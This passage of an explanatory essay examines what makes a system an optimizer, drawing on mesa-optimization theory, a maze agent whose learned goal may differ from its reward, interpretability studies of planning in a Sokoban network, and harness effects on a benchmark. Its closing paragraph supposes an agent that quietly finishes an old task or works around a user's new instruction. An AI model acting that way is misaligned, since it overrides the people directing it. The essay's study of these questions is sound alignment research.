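Filan also rejected the idea that an optimizer is a system whose behaviour we can usefully predict only by assuming a goal. By that definition, a program would stop being an optimizer once somebody could read its source code and work out its behaviour mechanically. His example of better evidence came from gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, where we can see from the procedure that each step improves the objective a little.

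*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives the best-known definition of this kind. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through plans or similar options and scores them using an objective explicitly represented inside the system. If training produces a neural network that meets this definition, the training algorithm is the *base optimizer* and the network is a *mesa-optimizer*. The reader of Flint's essay who raised the off-switch objection similarly suggested that an agent is an optimizer if it plans towards a goal using abstractions. The reader offered this as a first attempt, reasoning that it is better to be vaguely right than precisely wrong, and thought it probably needed broadening because it leaves out evolution.

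Looking inside a system can settle some questions that its behaviour leaves open. In an example from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a network learns to find its way through mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. A tester who moves the agent around in these mazes will find the same target set whichever goal it has. A maze with a blue door and a red object would show which goal it has, but the tester has to think of trying one. Someone who could find the objective inside the network would know the goal without running that test.

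Behaviour also doesn't show whether a system can't do something or won't. Shah gave the example that he could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't. He criticized Flint's framework for leaving out motivation and trying.

One of Filan's readers thought that behaviour might be enough after all. The reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in a fairly narrow range of circumstances, while this one would stay on even if people did their best to remove it. This is a good way to tell the two caps apart, but it is the context-set test again, and running it would mean trying to remove a superintelligent cap that resists.

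The internal criterion excludes the tree. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, plants aren't trying to achieve anything and only follow heuristics that evolution selected for them. Kosoy's review gives a reason to prefer a narrower category. Under Flint's definition, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from dangerous AI. But someone predicting what the tree will do after a storm needs to know that it grows back, and knowing that it has no search procedure doesn't help predict this.

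The criterion may also leave out the program that minimizes a function by algebra, because it solves for the answer directly, without comparing candidates. In a later review of his essay, Filan still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, but he knew of no definition that would let people check for optimization from the mechanism alone. *Risks from Learned Optimization* similarly says in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

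### A model and its interface

Search is harder to locate when the work is divided between parts. In the discussion of Flint's essay, Shah argued that if deep learning leads to an AI as general as a human, training must have created a new optimizing system. He reasoned that deep learning needs too much data for developers to train a network from scratch for every task, since each network would have to relearn how the world works.

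A reader replied with the example of a very large model and an interface that consults it. Most of the intelligence is in the model, which has learned to predict real-world data but has no task until the interface supplies one. Developers might even write the interface by hand. The reader thought this example contradicted Shah's claim, because neither piece is an optimizing AI by itself.

Shah answered that he had meant the whole system. He agreed that it doesn't fit the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he dislikes. He usually uses "inner optimization" to mean that running the trained model carries out some kind of "reasoning". That covers the reader's case, but reasoning is no easier to find in a network than search is.

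The stricter definition can give an odd answer about which part is the optimizer. Suppose the interface is twenty lines of code that generate a thousand plans, use the model to predict each one's outcome, score the predictions by the user's instructions and carry out the best plan. The interface contains both the loop and the objective, so it is the optimizer under the stricter definition, even though almost any programmer could rewrite those twenty lines in an afternoon and replacing the model with a poor one would ruin the plans.

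Flint proposed another way to think about such systems, which is to treat a general AI as a function that takes a goal and returns an object with that goal written into it, just as the vase robot has a destination in its memory. A slightly different object therefore acts in the world for each task. On this view, the model and interface have no target until somebody types one in, so it would be a mistake to search them for one before then. Shah similarly concluded that his own argument gave reason to expect training to produce a general system, but little indication of which task that system would pursue. He thought human instructions might be able to retarget it.

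### Solvers inside solvers

A component that clearly optimizes may still have a different target from the whole system. The reader who described the algebraic program pointed out that many programs use iterative optimization only for subproblems. The standard way of finding eigenvalues, for example, runs a series of searches, each in a narrower space than the last.

A small case with numbers shows how this works. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the coordinates of a direction in space, so that $x^2 + y^2 + z^2 = 1$, and give each direction the score

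$$5x^2 + 3y^2 + z^2.$$

The eigenvalues are 5, 3 and 1. To find them, a program calls a solver that climbs to the highest-scoring direction, the $x$-axis, which scores 5. It then calls the solver again but restricts it to directions at right angles to the first, and the solver finds the $y$-axis, which scores 3. The only direction left is the $z$-axis, which scores 1.

If a programmer forgets the restriction, each call climbs to the $x$-axis and the program outputs 5, 5 and 5. The solver works correctly each time, and would recover if someone overwrote its estimate mid-search. The fault is in the surrounding code, which isn't an iterative optimizer and doesn't correct itself. Even without the bug, if someone replaces the stored $x$-axis with the $y$-axis after the first search, the second search finds the $x$-axis again and the program outputs 5, 5 and 1.

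An inner program can also reach the wrong target without affecting the outer program's success. The equation $x^2 - 2x - 1 = 0$ has the solutions $1 + \sqrt{2}$ and $1 - \sqrt{2}$. A program that finds them might call the square-root program for $\sqrt{2}$. If the square-root program settles at $-\sqrt{2}$ instead, adding that value to 1 and subtracting it from 1 still gives both solutions, in the opposite order.

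The reader concluded that if an AI optimizes subproblems iteratively and combines the results in some other way, aligning the inner solvers may not be the same as aligning the AI. The reader suspected that a lot of reasoning works like this, by breaking a problem with many variables into linked problems with few. In the eigenvalue program, for example, an inspector who looked only for search would find three successful optimizations and miss the bug.

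### A network that learned to plan

The best evidence of a planner that nobody programmed comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. Its training was *model-free*, meaning the network had no built-in model of how moves change the board. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and it updates all three layers three times before each move.

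Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They first looked for plans with *linear probes*, simple formulas fitted to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both sets could also predict "never". A probe that reads only the 32 numbers for one square has 160 parameters, which is probably too few to work out the game. The probes predicted far better than others that were given the board but not the network's memory.

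Across the whole board, the predictions form connected routes, which grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. The network often begins with a route that won't work, such as one through a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind the box, and then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the 15 extra updates made the decoded plans more accurate.

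A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues next tried to change the network's plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" pattern to the network's memory for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random patterns of similar size for comparison.

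| Route changed | Pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's walk to the boxes | from the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| the agent's walk to the boxes | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| the last box's path to its target | from the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| the last box's path to its target | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns changed the agent's walk surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. It seems fairly easy to knock the agent off a short path by accident. The strongest evidence therefore comes from the box's path in the third layer, where the probe's patterns succeeded about twenty times as often as random ones.

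Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in more detail in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a plan inside the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. This gives the network time for extra computation, and training encourages it, but an observer might take it for a failure to optimize.

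*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) went on to show how the network builds the plan. The network stores future moves in particular *channels*, each of which holds one number per square. Some of its connections extend a route one square at a time and also pass a negative signal back along a route that has hit an obstacle. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also strengthened the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

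Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. The evidence for search is strong, but it is weaker for an explicit objective. They think the numbers in the path channels behave somewhat like estimates of how good each move is. But these numbers don't reflect the length of a route, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training. The network selects short routes because they join up first and shut out the longer ones. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. So at least one of the network's apparent goals, taking short routes, isn't represented anywhere in it. It is a side effect of how the search runs, which makes it more like a plant's heuristic than an objective.

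Researchers now look for plans in language models too. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between representations that let a probe read future output and "planning sites", where copying in values from another run changes the output. Earlier work it cites suggests that the site's location varies between models. In most open models with up to 30 billion parameters, it stays at the last word, while in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku there is evidence that it moves to the line break. Finding the planning site in one model therefore doesn't reliably show where it is in another.

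### Changing the plan without changing the target

Unlike turning the dial on a thermostat, the Sokoban interventions didn't give the system a new target set. Bush and colleagues changed the network's route, but counted an intervention as a success only if every box still ended up on a target. They also tried steering the network towards good plans in levels that it normally fails, where a change of plan could help it reach the target set it already had.

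Moving the target squares on the board changes where the network pushes the boxes, and this is the closest thing to a direct way of setting its goal. Inside the network, Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mostly encode where the targets are, along with some positions of boxes and the agent. Inserting a false target into those channels would be a better test of retargeting than making the network take a new route.

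The part of a network that gives an experimenter the most control need not be the planner. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how often they could change the agent's next move by changing one group of channels. They succeeded 99.7% of the time with the channels that just pass the next move on to the output, compared with 86.3% for the box-movement channels, which hold most of the plan, and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels. Like the valve, the channels with the highest rate have the most direct effect on what happens, but what they pass on is determined elsewhere.

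Sometimes a system can reach its goal only if the planner inside it aims somewhere else. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) studies planners that use a learned model to predict the results of actions, then score those results by their distance from a goal. It proves that this scoring can leave a planner stuck even when its predictions are perfect. For example, suppose a robot is behind a long wall and its goal is on the other side. Every route around the wall first takes the robot further from the goal, so if it looks only a few steps ahead, staying put gets the best score.

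*Aim Short to Reach Far* gives the planner a nearby target from recorded experience instead of the final goal. The model and the planner are unchanged, but the system reaches goals that it otherwise misses. The planner pursues one intermediate state after another while the whole system pursues the final goal, so if we inferred the system's goal from the planner's current target, we would be wrong until the final stage.

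### One model in two harnesses

Today's AI agents consist of a model and a *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what carries over from one turn to the next. A result from September 2026 shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

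More reasoning by the model doesn't make up the difference between harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

The headline goes too far, though. The article reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. Switching from Sol to Astra in that harness therefore raised the score by 55 points, and moving Astra to the Provider Adapter raised it by another 37. To separate the effects of the model and the harness, we would also need Sol's score in the Provider Adapter, and even then part of the gain might depend on using Astra and the adapter together.

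These results show that performance depends on the whole system, as Flint's approach would lead us to expect. But a benchmark score measures the share of tasks a system completes, not how well it recovers from perturbations. Testing that would require interfering during a game, for instance by moving a piece, deleting some of the notes or restoring an earlier version of the reasoning, and seeing whether the agent still wins. A system that scores 99.9% without interference could be more fragile than one that scores 62.7% but recovers well in the games it knows how to play.

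### Whose goal is terminal?

A goal is *terminal* if a system pursues it for its own sake, and *instrumental* if the system pursues it only for what it leads to. If a system as a whole and the planner inside it have different targets, a natural suggestion is that the terminal goal is the target of whichever part does most of the steering.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a reason to look for search inside AI systems. After training, a network's actions depend on its internal workings and no longer on the reward that shaped it. If the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches for plans itself, then in new surroundings it will follow the objective it uses to choose between them. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people who decide not to have children are acting on their brains' objectives instead. Predicting their behavior from what evolution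 rewarded would have given the wrong answer.

The Sokoban network is a less clear case. In training, the agent lost points for every step, so the short route was better, but it took the long route when Bush and colleagues wrote that route into its plan. The plan had priority over saving steps. A harder test would be to write in a plan that leaves one box off its target. If the agent followed it, the plan would have priority over solving the level as well. The network's tendency to repair its own bad plans suggests that it would try to fix this one, in which case the plan is only a means to solving the level. But Bush and colleagues renewed the "never" patterns at every step, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly the network would have gone back to the short route without them.

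*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a language model similar to the one that separates a valve's effect on the room from the valve's position. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, acted as an agent that had to reach a goal square in a grid. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent needed a key. It collected the key and reached the goal every time. In another version there was no door, so an agent that pursues the key only as a means to the goal should ignore it. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it.

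This doesn't make the key a terminal goal. The agent picks up the key automatically when it enters the key's square, so a few of those pickups may have been accidental, and the agent reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door. When it had to choose between the key and the goal square, it nearly always chose the goal square. The agent seems to have kept some attraction to keys from tasks in which they are useful, perhaps from the model's training text.

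Arghal and colleagues also used probes, and found a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long in the model's internal activity. They could decode more of the map and the longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning than afterwards, when the activity was more about the next move. So a researcher who looked for the agent's goal just before it acted might find mainly the direction of its next step.

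The argument for putting the goal in the part that steers most is also weak because steering can mean several things. In the eigenvalue program, the solver does nearly all the computing, but the code around it sets each problem. On a voyage, the captain does nearly all the steering, but the owners can send him to Lisbon. The channels with the most direct control over the Sokoban agent only relay its next move. Even *Risks from Learned Optimization* doesn't put the goal in a part of the network. It warns that "mesa-optimizer" means the whole network that carries out the search, not a smaller agent inside it.

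A better guide is whether anything else in the system can override the part's target. Nothing resets the maze network's objective after training, so if the network contains a planner that seeks red things, reaching red things is a terminal goal. In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, the rest of the system gives the planner each new target, so the planner's targets are instrumental no matter how much steering it does.

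For an AI agent with a model, a harness and a user, which part is the optimizer may depend on how the model responds when the user changes the task halfway through. If the agent drops its old plan and makes a new one, the old target was instrumental to following instructions. If it quietly finishes the first task, or works around the new instruction, the old target has priority over the user's new one, even if the user originally chose both.
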